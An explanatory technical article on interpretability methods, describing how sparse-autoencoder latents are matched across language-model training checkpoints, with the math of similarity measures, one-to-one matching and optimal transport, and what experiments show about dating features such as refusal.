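# Matching interpretable features across training checkpoints to find when safety-relevant concepts emerge

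## Features, dictionaries and checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, often billions of them, through small corrections called steps, and a run may take several hundred thousand steps. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers who study the internals of these models have mostly looked at the last checkpoint. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of separate units. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as a script, a topic or a kind of request.

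Suppose a researcher fits a sparse autoencoder to a finished chat model and finds a unit that fires on requests the model refuses. Knowing whether that unit existed at step 1,000, when the model's predictions were still poor, would help narrow down which part of training produced it. The same is true of units that fire when a model deceives. But this autoencoder was fitted only to the finished model, so the researcher has to fit another to the step-1,000 checkpoint and then decide which of its units, if any, is an earlier version of the original.

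### From activations to a dictionary

As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. The vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In Pythia-410M, which belongs to a family of small public models used throughout this literature, the residual stream has 1,024 entries.

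A single entry of an activation vector, or a single neuron, seldom represents just one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

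In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when they were rare. A readout along one direction then also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this interference stays low because rare features seldom occur together.

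A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Its output $z$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $d$, and each entry is one latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent either fires with a positive value or is zero. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. The columns together form the dictionary. The word "feature" is best kept for the thing in the model that a latent is supposed to capture,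 because the latent may not match it.

With more latents than dimensions, copying $x$ perfectly would be easy and would teach nobody anything. The training loss therefore puts a price on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much they cost. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a loss of this kind in one of the first applications to language models. It has a side effect: the cheapest way to lower the penalty is to shrink every latent a little, including those that ought to fire strongly. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and used the TopK rule instead,

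$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2,$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly. With this rule they fitted a dictionary of 16 million latents to GPT-4.

### Why latent 512 is not latent 512

Neither loss depends on the order of the latents. Exchanging the encoder rows, biases and decoder columns of latents 512 and 7 leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. A dictionary with $n$ latents therefore has $n!$ equally good orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. Latent 512 in one dictionary thus has no relation to latent 512 in a dictionary that started from other weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that even in the ideal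 case a method can recover feature directions only up to order, sign and scale.

Even two dictionaries fit to the same checkpoint contain partly different latents, so matching them is harder than recovering a shuffled order. They do at least describe the same activations, so their decoder directions lie in the same space and can be compared by the angle between them.

Different checkpoints may not share the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a model's internal vectors by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. This applies to the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Nothing in training requires the coordinates to stay fixed, so a feature could keep its role while its direction changes.

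Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, prove that a single training step moves the activations by less than any chosen $\epsilon$ if the learning rate is small enough and the model's gradients and sensitivity to its weights are bounded. But saved checkpoints are often a thousand steps apart, and over that distance the bound allows a thousand times as much movement. In Pythia and GPT-2 models, they found that feature directions keep drifting well after the features have taken on a recognisable meaning, and settle only late in training. They also started each dictionary from the weights of the previous one so that each latent kept its number, but the meaning of some latents still changed.

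*Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes a direct comparison, though on a different object, the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its last activation vector into scores for the next token. A dictionary fitted to the final version of that matrix reconstructed the final version well but failed on early ones. Thirty-two dictionaries fitted separately, one per snapshot, could each describe their own snapshot, but their entries were not numbered consistently across snapshots. Crosscoders avoid this numbering problem by fitting one set of latents to several checkpoints at once.

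A researcher can run the same passages through every checkpoint and record how strongly each latent fires on each token. This record is the latent's firing pattern. Each entry refers to the same token at every checkpoint, so firing patterns can be compared even if the coordinates change.

### Births, deaths and rearrangements

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use such records to define their terms. They pair the latents of consecutive checkpoints and accept a pair if the two firing patterns correlate at 0.5 or more. A lineage is an unbroken chain of accepted pairs. If latent 2,210 at step 1,000 pairs with latent 87 at step 10,000, which in turn pairs with latent 5,904 at step 40,000, the three form one lineage. A birth is a latent that starts firing and has no partner at the previous checkpoint, such as a latent for Korean text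 at step 10,000 when no latent at step 1,000 responded to Korean. A death is a latent that stops firing and has no partner at the next checkpoint, as might happen to a latent for a chance mixture of punctuation marks.

These terms depend on thresholds. A single pair that correlates at 0.48 splits a lineage in two, even though the model may have changed very little. Stecher and colleagues count a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 100 of 20,000 sampled token positions (0.5 percent). A latent for requests that a chat model would refuse might well fire less often than that in ordinary web text, and its whole history would go unrecorded.

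Pairing also assumes that each latent turns into exactly one other latent, which is often false. A broad latent can split into several narrower ones, and several latents can merge into one. Bricken and colleagues saw both when they fitted dictionaries of increasing size to one small model. With 512 latents, a single latent covered base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, there were three: one mostly for the letters, one mostly for the digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Because the model was the same throughout, these changes came from the dictionary, and a split between two checkpoints may too.

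It may not even reflect any finer structure in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on error and sparsity combined than the best two-latent dictionary.

Absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent that fires on words beginning with S, except "short". On that word, the "starts with S" direction is instead included in another latent, which fires on "short" in all its spellings. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", so that the activation on "short" is $w_1 + w_2$. Two clean latents reconstruct it by firing once each, with an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with decoder direction $w_1 + w_2$ reconstructs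 it equally well with a penalty of 1. This calculation assumes perpendicular features of equal strength and does not prove that every optimal solution involves absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested.

This could distort a history of refusal. A general latent for refused requests could stop firing on requests about weapons because a weapons latent has absorbed those cases. The general latent would then fire on fewer requests from one checkpoint to the next, perhaps few enough to end its lineage, even though the model's representations had not changed.

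### Three dates for one feature

Saying that a feature "emerged" at some step can mean any of three things, each with its own test and its own date. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from information that some decoder can extract to a full account of the mechanism. The three dates correspond to claims at different levels of a scale like this.

The earliest is usually the step at which researchers can read the feature's direction from the activations. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activation vectors, here from refused and answered requests. A probe can score well before the model has learned the concept. Bricken and colleagues shuffled all the weights of a small trained model, fitted a dictionary to the result, and still got many latents for single words. Since a random network's activations still carry information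 about which words are in the input, a probe at step 0 might tell dangerous requests from harmless ones by vocabulary alone. A probe's score at step 1,000 therefore means little until the score at step 0 is subtracted.

A probe can also fail when the model does represent the feature. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features, each present with probability $p$, that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. The best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.99 when $p$ is 1 percent.

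A second date is the step at which a latent starts to fire on the relevant texts. This date depends on the dictionary as much as on the model, because the dictionary's size, sparsity setting and seed all affect whether it contains such a latent. A latent's firing pattern and decoder direction can also develop at different times. Stecher and colleagues followed roughly fifty long-lived latents in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000, the firing patterns already resembled the final ones, but the decoder directions were still close to random.

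The last date is the step from which removing the latent changes what the model does. Ablating a latent means subtracting its contribution from the activation vector and then running the rest of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent for apostrophes, the next-token score for "s" fell most. For a refusal latent, the test is whether the model starts to comply with requests it had refused. That date cannot come before the model refuses anything, and a model at step 1,000 has normally had no training in refusal. The answer to the opening question could therefore be yes by a probe or a firing pattern, but no by ablation.

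The tests can also give different results within a single checkpoint. In an experiment by Chanin and colleagues, a probe detected the initial S in the token "short", but the latent for S-words did not fire. Ablation suggested that the model was relying on a latent for "short" instead. That latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it had no significant effect. Someone who dated the S feature by its most obvious latent would have marked it absent on a word where the model was using it.

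### Which checkpoints are public

All of this needs model checkpoints saved early in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the standard collection in *Pythia*, with 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The checkpoints are from step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. The order of the training data is known, so researchers can look up which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine further training runs from other seeds, which researchers can use to check whether an emergence date recurs across runs.

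Pythia leaves a large gap here because its models are trained only to predict text from a fixed collection, with no later stage that teaches them to follow or refuse instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by releasing intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including checkpoints from the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In autumn 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) similarly released its major intermediate checkpoints and one model per later training stage, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) released checkpoints from every major stage through reinforcement learning.

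The same step number represents a different amount of training in each of these suites. In Pythia, step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of the run. In the larger Olmo 3 model, it comes after about 8.4 billion tokens, based on the checkpoint list in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), and the first stage of that run continues to step 656,000.

Developers release no intermediate checkpoints from most frontier training runs. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish fully open models from open-weight ones, whose developers publish only the final weights. Developers of closed models do not publish even those. Training data are no easier to get, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) lists them among the subjects on which large developers disclose least. Outside researchers can therefore determine when features emerge only in models well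 below the frontier, and work on tracking dictionaries through pretraining has mostly used models with fewer than two billion parameters.

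## Theory: what makes two latents the same feature

Stecher and colleagues count two latents as the same feature when their firing patterns correlate at 0.5 or more. Other researchers compare decoder directions and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Each rule combines a similarity measure with a procedure for choosing matches, and changing either can make the same feature seem to persist, split or vanish. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses both parts and proves that two common measures can contradict each other completely.

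### Three measures of similarity

Take latent $j$ from one dictionary and latent $k$ from another. Let $h_j(x)$ be the strength with which latent $j$ fires on token $x$, let $d_j$ be its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average over a fixed set of evaluation texts. The simplest measure is the cosine between the two directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle.$$

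It needs no text at all, only the weights of the two dictionaries. Co-activation ignores the directions and compares the firing patterns. With $r_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}$ for the typical strength (root mean square) of latent $j$, it is

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{r_j\,r_k}.$$

Co-activation is 0 when the latents never fire on the same token and 1 when their strengths are proportional on every token. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it does not subtract each latent's average, which matters for latents that fire often. Two unrelated latents that each fire at constant strength on half of all tokens have a co-activation of 0.5 but a correlation of 0. If each fires on 1 percent of tokens instead, their co-activation is 0.01, close to their correlation of 0.

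Causal similarity compares what ablation does to the output. Write $a(x)$ for the activation vector and $F$ for the rest of the model, which turns that vector into scores for the next token. Ablating latent $j$ changes the scores by $e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$. With $R_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2}$ for the typical size of this change, the measure is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle e_j, e_k\rangle}{R_j\,R_k}.$$

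A value of 1 means that ablating either latent shifts the scores in the same way on every token, up to one overall factor. A value of −1 means that the shifts are opposite.

Suvorikova and colleagues define decoder cosine, co-activation and causal similarity for dictionaries trained at the same location in one fixed model. Between checkpoints, the coordinates of the activation space can drift, which affects decoder cosine but not the other two measures. Causal similarity is unaffected because it compares scores with one entry per vocabulary item, and each entry refers to the same item throughout training.

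Two small examples prove that decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree. Suppose every activation vector is a multiple $s$ of one direction $g$, with $s$ sometimes below 2 and sometimes above. Two latents with decoder direction $g$ can reconstruct these vectors perfectly if one fires when $s$ is at most 2 and the other fires when $s$ is larger. Their cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Now suppose every vector is $s(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent can reconstruct $s g_1$ and another $s g_2$. They always fire together, so their co-activation is 1, but their cosine is 0.

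Both cases can occur even when the reconstruction score is good. Sparsity gives some protection against the second, because a single latent for the combined direction has a lower L1 penalty than two latents, as in absorption. It doesn't protect against the first, because the penalty is $s$ with or without the cut at 2.

How do these two measures bear on the causal one? If a latent's contribution is small, ablating it changes the scores by approximately $-h_j J d_j$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that records how each score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation vector. When $J$ is the same for every token, causal similarity splits into two factors:

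$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx \rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

The similarity of two latents' effects therefore cannot exceed their co-activation, so two latents that rarely fire together cannot have similar effects by this measure, however close their directions are. The directions enter the measure only after $J$ has transformed them, which can drastically change the angle between them. For example, if $d_j$ and $d_k$ are proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and of length 1, their cosine is 0.98, which would pass any threshold in use. But if the later layers do not respond to $u$, only the $v$ parts reach the output, and the two latents push the scores in opposite directions.

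The same algebra extends to two checkpoints with Jacobians $J$ and $J'$. The second factor becomes $\cos(Jd_j, J'd_k)$, which compares the directions after each checkpoint's Jacobian maps them to token scores, so drift in the internal coordinates no longer distorts the comparison.

All of this is an approximation, because the slopes of a real language model vary from token to token. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using the output's curvature along the whole ablation path. The curvature at the starting point is not enough. For example, the function $F(s) = s + Ks^3$ has slope 1 and curvature 0 at 0, yet removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by $-1-K$, where the slope predicts $-1$. Finding out whether two latents both cause refusals therefore requires running the ablations.

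### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The quickest way to match latents using a table of similarities is to pair each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary. Several latents can then share a partner, and the matches depend on which dictionary one starts from.

One-to-one matching allows each latent a single partner and looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total similarity,

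$$\max_{\pi} \sum_j s(j, \pi(j)).$$

Trying all $n!$ pairings is impossible for realistic dictionaries, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the highest total similarity in time that grows roughly as $n^3$. Maximising the total may leave an individual latent without its closest match. Suppose latent A1 has similarity 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.2 to B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this totals 1.65 and the other one-to-one pairing totals 1.1.

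The algorithm also pairs every latent, however poor the fit, so researchers discard pairs whose cosine similarity is below a threshold, commonly 0.7. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) match encoder and decoder directions separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. Agreement on the partner alone is weak evidence, because the best available partner may still be a bad one. In one pair, the two matchings agreed, but the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6. One latent responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

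Some matching methods avoid arbitrary choices. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) links every pair of latents whose similarity reaches 0.7, then looks for the largest set of links in which no latent appears twice. A stricter variant keeps a link only if neither latent has any other link, which discards every ambiguous case, including all latents that have split into several close copies.

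### A latent that splits 70/30

One-to-one matching goes wrong predictably when a latent splits. Suppose a single latent at one checkpoint fires on both requests about weapons and requests about drugs. In the next checkpoint's dictionary, one latent fires on the weapons requests and another on the drugs requests, each exactly as strongly as the original did. A latent's energy is its average squared strength, $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. Suppose the weapons latent has 70 percent of the original's energy and the drugs latent has 30 percent.

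Wherever the weapons latent fires, its strength equals the original's. The numerator of the co-activation is therefore the weapons latent's own energy, 0.7 times the original's energy $m$, and

$$\rho = \frac{0.7\,m}{\sqrt{m \cdot 0.7\,m}} = \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84.$$

For the drugs latent, the same calculation gives $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7 classifies the weapons latent as the surviving original and the drugs latent as a birth. The birth is false because the original already responded to drugs requests.

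Lowering the threshold to 0.5 does not fix this, because the original already has its one partner. Using decoder cosines does not fix it either. If both new latents kept the original's direction, each would have a cosine of 1 with it, but one would still go unmatched. Splitting into more parts makes the record worse, because a part's similarity to the whole is the square root of its share of the energy. A part therefore needs 49 percent of the energy to reach the 0.7 threshold. If the original splits into three equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.58, and the matching records one death and three births.

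### Transport plans

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the list of pairs with a table of fractions. The mathematics is that of optimal transport, which deals with the cheapest way to move a given stock of material from one set of places to another. The material here is energy. Latent $j$ of the first dictionary holds a share $a_j$ of that dictionary's total energy, and latent $k$ of the second holds a share $b_k$. The cost of moving energy between them is

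$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho(j,k)),$$

which is 0 for identical firing patterns and 2 for latents that never fire together. A transport plan is a table $P$ of non-negative numbers whose rows sum to the shares $a_j$ and whose columns sum to the shares $b_k$. These are the marginal constraints. They ensure that the plan accounts for all the energy on both sides and gives no latent more than it has. Among all such tables, the method selects the one that minimises

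$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b).$$

The first part is the total cost of the plan, which also measures how far apart the two dictionaries are. The second part, the entropy term, measures how far $P$ is from the table $a \otimes b$, in which every latent spreads its energy over all latents of the other dictionary in proportion to their shares. The plan is therefore sharp when $\varepsilon$ is small and blurs toward this table as $\varepsilon$ grows. For any positive $\varepsilon$ there is exactly one best plan, which varies smoothly with the data, and a fast procedure called Sinkhorn iteration computes it. Suvorikova and colleagues used this smoothness to derive confidence intervals for the fractions.

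The fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$. In the weapons and drugs example, taken by itself, the original latent has all the energy on one side, and the new latents have 0.7 and 0.3 on the other. Only one table meets the constraints, so the plan gives a 70/30 split for any $\varepsilon$. In a full dictionary, the plan also distributes the energy of other latents, so the fractions may differ from 70/30.

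The plan also reveals absorption that one-to-one matching would miss. Suppose a more specific latent absorbs 20 percent of a general latent's energy, as the latent for "short" did with words beginning with S. The general latent has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ to its reduced successor, and the specific latent has a similarity of 1 to the one that replaces it. One-to-one matching therefore finds two good pairs and shows no change. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the plan moves 80 percent of the general latent to its successor and 20 percent to the absorbing latent. The proof assumes that general and specific features have proportional strengths wherever they overlap. With causal similarities in place of co-activations, the plan can fail to recover the absorbed fraction when the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions.

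Following latents through training requires chaining plans over many checkpoints. If the weapons latent later splits into two equal parts, multiplying the fractions gives 35, 35 and 30 percent of the original. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the chained plan equals the direct plan from first to last checkpoint when latents only split, no two latents in the same dictionary fire together, and $\varepsilon$ is 0. For small positive $\varepsilon$, the two plans differ by an amount at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. In real dictionaries, latents do fire together, because each token is described by several of them.

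The marginal constraints make it harder to date a feature's emergence, because every latent must receive its full share of energy from the earlier dictionary, even if it is new. If a new latent holds 2 percent of the later dictionary's energy, the plan matches it to 2 percent of the earlier dictionary's energy, at a transport cost close to 2 per unit. A new feature is therefore visible only in the transport costs. One can look for it by measuring what fraction of a latent's energy comes from earlier latents above a chosen similarity, but this reintroduces a threshold. An alternative is unbalanced transport, which permits departures from the constraints but penalises them. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that one of their stability results also holds for unbalanced transport, but all their experiments with language models use balanced transport.

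A related problem is that a feature that only became stronger can look like a merger. Suppose a latent's firing pattern stays the same while its share of the energy doubles from 1 to 2 percent. The old latent can supply at most half of the new one's share, so the plan has to draw the rest from other latents.

### What transport shows on small models

The most detailed experiments in the paper use TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters trained on children's stories. Suvorikova and colleagues fitted five dictionaries, each with 64 latents, 16 of which are active on each token. They trained all five on the same stories in the same order and changed only the seed. They evaluated the dictionaries on 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family.

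How much these dictionaries agree depends mainly on the measure, even at the same threshold. Only 1.1 percent of latents have a counterpart at 0.7 or above by decoder cosine, compared with 29 percent by co-activation on the family texts and 31 percent on the animal texts. Dense firing probably accounts for part of the gap, since a quarter of the latents are active on any token and even unrelated ones often fire together.

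The fractions can reveal an asymmetry between two latents that a verdict of "match" or "no match" would hide. For example, latent 21 of one dictionary and latent 13 of another both fire mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family texts, the plan moves 98.75 percent of latent 21 to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76 percent of latent 13. Both percentages describe the same quantity of energy, so latent 13's share must be about 1.8 times as large as latent 21's. Even if all of latent 21 moved to latent 13, it would make up only about 55.5 percent of it. This suggests that latent 13 covers what latent 21 covers and more, although a difference in strength alone would produce the same asymmetry.

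The cost between dictionaries also depends on the evaluation texts. It averaged 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on family, a difference of 2.6 percent, and was higher on family for all ten pairs of dictionaries. The same was true of all 190 pairs when Suvorikova and colleagues extended the experiment to 20 seeds. About 64 percent of the difference came from the energy weights, because different latents dominate in different texts, and the rest came from the similarities. Hungarian matching on the same co-activations showed no clear difference between the two sets of texts.

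This ranking did not generalise. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten seeds each, the confidence interval for the difference between the topics included zero. But individual fractions still depended on the topic. Even with the dictionaries fixed, the fraction that one latent or group of latents sent to another changed significantly in between 55 and 91 of the 120 tests per setting. Tracing the history of a refusal latent would therefore require the same evaluation texts at every checkpoint, and those texts would have to contain requests that a model might refuse.

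The entropy setting has a surprisingly large effect. Suvorikova and colleagues compared each TinyStories-1M dictionary with itself, where a perfect plan would leave every latent's energy in place. They also compared different dictionaries and computed each latent's effective number of partners, which would be 5 for a latent spread evenly over five partners.

| $\varepsilon$ | Energy that stays in place when a dictionary is compared with itself | Effective number of partners in another dictionary, out of 64 |
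|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the setting for the main topic comparison, the cost of comparing a dictionary with itself was already about 0.38, against roughly 1.03 between different seeds. Larger dictionaries blur at smaller values of $\varepsilon$. At 0.10, between 77 and 81 percent of the energy stayed in place for GPT-2, but only 28 to 29 percent for Pythia-160M. A plan that moves over 70 percent of the energy when the two dictionaries are identical cannot reveal a 70/30 split. Reducing $\varepsilon$ sharpens the plan but makes it more sensitive to errors in the similarities. By the paper's bound, an error of at most $\delta$ in every cost can shift up to $\delta/\varepsilon$ of the total energy into or out of any set of cells. Anyone who applies the method to Pythia checkpoints should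 run the self-comparison first.

The cost for a whole dictionary is also a poor guide to any one rare feature. Across the six larger combinations of model and dictionary size, between 2 and 16 latents held half of the energy, and these often fired on punctuation and function words. The many weak latents that together held 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total cost. A researcher interested in refusal therefore has to read the row for the refusal latent.

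The confidence intervals also fail when informative texts are scarce. In a simulation where one document in 200 had a large effect, Suvorikova and colleagues drew 200 samples of 64 documents, and 145 of the samples contained no such document. Regions meant to contain the true plan 95 percent of the time contained it in 27.5 percent of the samples. With 4,096 documents per sample, they contained it 93.5 percent of the time. Evaluating a refusal latent on ordinary web text would raise much the same problem, because few of the texts would activate it.

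### Transport between contexts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses the same mathematics to match latents between layers of one model, where decoder directions belong to different spaces. It represents each latent by the contexts in which it fires.

For every latent, they take the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly and weight them by firing strength. They then look up the activation vector of each of those tokens in the target layer, even if the latent belongs to another layer, so that all latents become weighted clouds of points in one space. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of turning one cloud into the other:

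$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\|x_p - x_q\|,$$

where $x_p$ and $x_q$ are points of the two clouds, and the rows and columns of $\pi$ must sum to the points' weights. To save time, they compute it only for the 25 candidates whose clouds have the closest centres, and then choose the nearest.

The rows and columns of this plan are contexts, and each pair of latents has its own plan. Suvorikova and colleagues instead compute a single plan whose rows and columns are the latents themselves. The method with separate plans ends by choosing each latent's nearest neighbour, so one latent can be chosen any number of times, and the result doesn't show what share of a latent goes to each partner. In the weapons and drugs example, a search from the original latent would return only one of its successors. Searching backwards from each successor would probably return the original both times,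 which would reveal the split but not its proportions.

In exchange, the method can match latents that don't fire on the same tokens. Latents that fire on different occurrences of "mother" have a co-activation of 0, but their clouds may lie close together. Doubling all of a latent's firing strengths also doesn't change the distance, though it would change an energy-weighted plan. Cao and colleagues prove a margin condition: if every estimated distance is off by no more than some amount, the method still picks the right partner whenever the best candidate is closer than the runner-up by more than twice that amount. Matches with a narrow lead can therefore be flagged as less certain.

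In a test of the method, a language model described both latents in each of 100 pairs and judged whether the descriptions meant the same thing. Between layers 12 and 13 of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, it accepted 58.6 percent of the method's matches, compared with 20.4 percent of nearest neighbours by decoder cosine. Between layers 12 and 25, the figures were 33.6 and 10.0 percent. For adjacent layers of GPT-2, the method was only slightly better, with 68.2 percent accepted compared with 66.2 percent.

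These gains probably don't come from transport. A simpler variant that replaced each cloud with its weighted centre and compared the centres did a little worse between adjacent layers, but better between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma (39.6 percent) and between the first and last layers of GPT-2. Most of the benefit seems to come from describing all latents in one layer's coordinates. That step would also work across checkpoints, because the same texts can be run through both models, but Cao and colleagues tested it only between layers of finished models.

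### When two dictionaries must agree

No matching procedure can recover counterparts that do not exist. Whether they should exist is a question about training, and Ghosh and colleagues give conditions under which the answer is yes. They measure the distance between two dictionaries with decoder matrices $D$ and $D'$ as

$$d_D = \min_{P}\,\|D - D'P\|_F,$$

where the columns have length 1, $P$ runs over all reorderings of them, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. They define the distance for encoders in the same way. Their theorem concerns one dictionary trained on $N$ activation vectors and another trained on a random fixed fraction of them. As $N$ grows, both distances converge to 0, provided that four assumptions hold:

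- The two runs have a common objective, meaning the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss on the same population of activations.
- Statistical consistency holds: with enough data, the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole population, uniformly over all possible dictionaries.
- Optimisation consistency holds: training gets ever closer to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
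- The features are identifiable: all dictionaries with the lowest population loss contain the same encoder and decoder directions up to one reordering, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

In the proof, both runs approach the minimum of the same loss, and only one set of directions attains that minimum, so both dictionaries approach that set. The argument does not depend on the subsample, so it also covers two seeds trained on identical data. If different seeds keep producing different dictionaries, either there is too little data or an assumption is false. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in the paper's experiments the share of strictly matched latents was still rising with the amount of data.

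Two runs on one checkpoint can easily have a common objective, and statistical consistency is plausible for features that occur often. Optimisation consistency is doubtful because the loss of a sparse autoencoder has many local minima, and training on more data is not guaranteed to reach the lowest one.

Identifiability is the most doubtful of the four. Suppose one feature always implies another, as a request about weapons implies a dangerous request. Let $z_1$ and $a_1$ be the strength and direction of the general feature, and $z_2$ and $a_2$ those of the specific one. Then for any $\lambda \geq 0$,

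$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

Both sides of the identity give the same vector with the same number of active latents, but they use different directions for the specific feature. If an encoder can compute these strengths, the two versions have the same TopK loss, so training has no unique set of directions to converge to. The identity comes from Peng and colleagues and applies to any hierarchy of concepts, including the kinds of request a model might refuse.

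Even if the theorem's assumptions held, agreement between runs would not imply that their latents are correct, because absorption can lower the loss and all runs might converge on the same absorbed latent. The theorem also assumes a common objective, which fits to different checkpoints do not share because their activations come from different models. It can therefore explain how much two fits to one checkpoint should agree, but it gives no guarantee about a lineage across checkpoints.

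### A rival account: atomic features

Peng and colleagues derive the uniqueness of the best dictionary from an assumption about the model. Suppose every representation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, called atoms, and sparse combinations of atoms stay distinguishable from one another. Suppose also that inputs exist for every combination of $K$ atoms, in sufficiently varied strengths. Then no exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ latents per input, and one with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them. An exact dictionary with $M$ latents that uses at most $K$ per input must consist of the atoms themselves, in some order.

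In their example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they have to describe a tree on its own and need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Using "tree" and "sidewalk" separately would have taken no more words.

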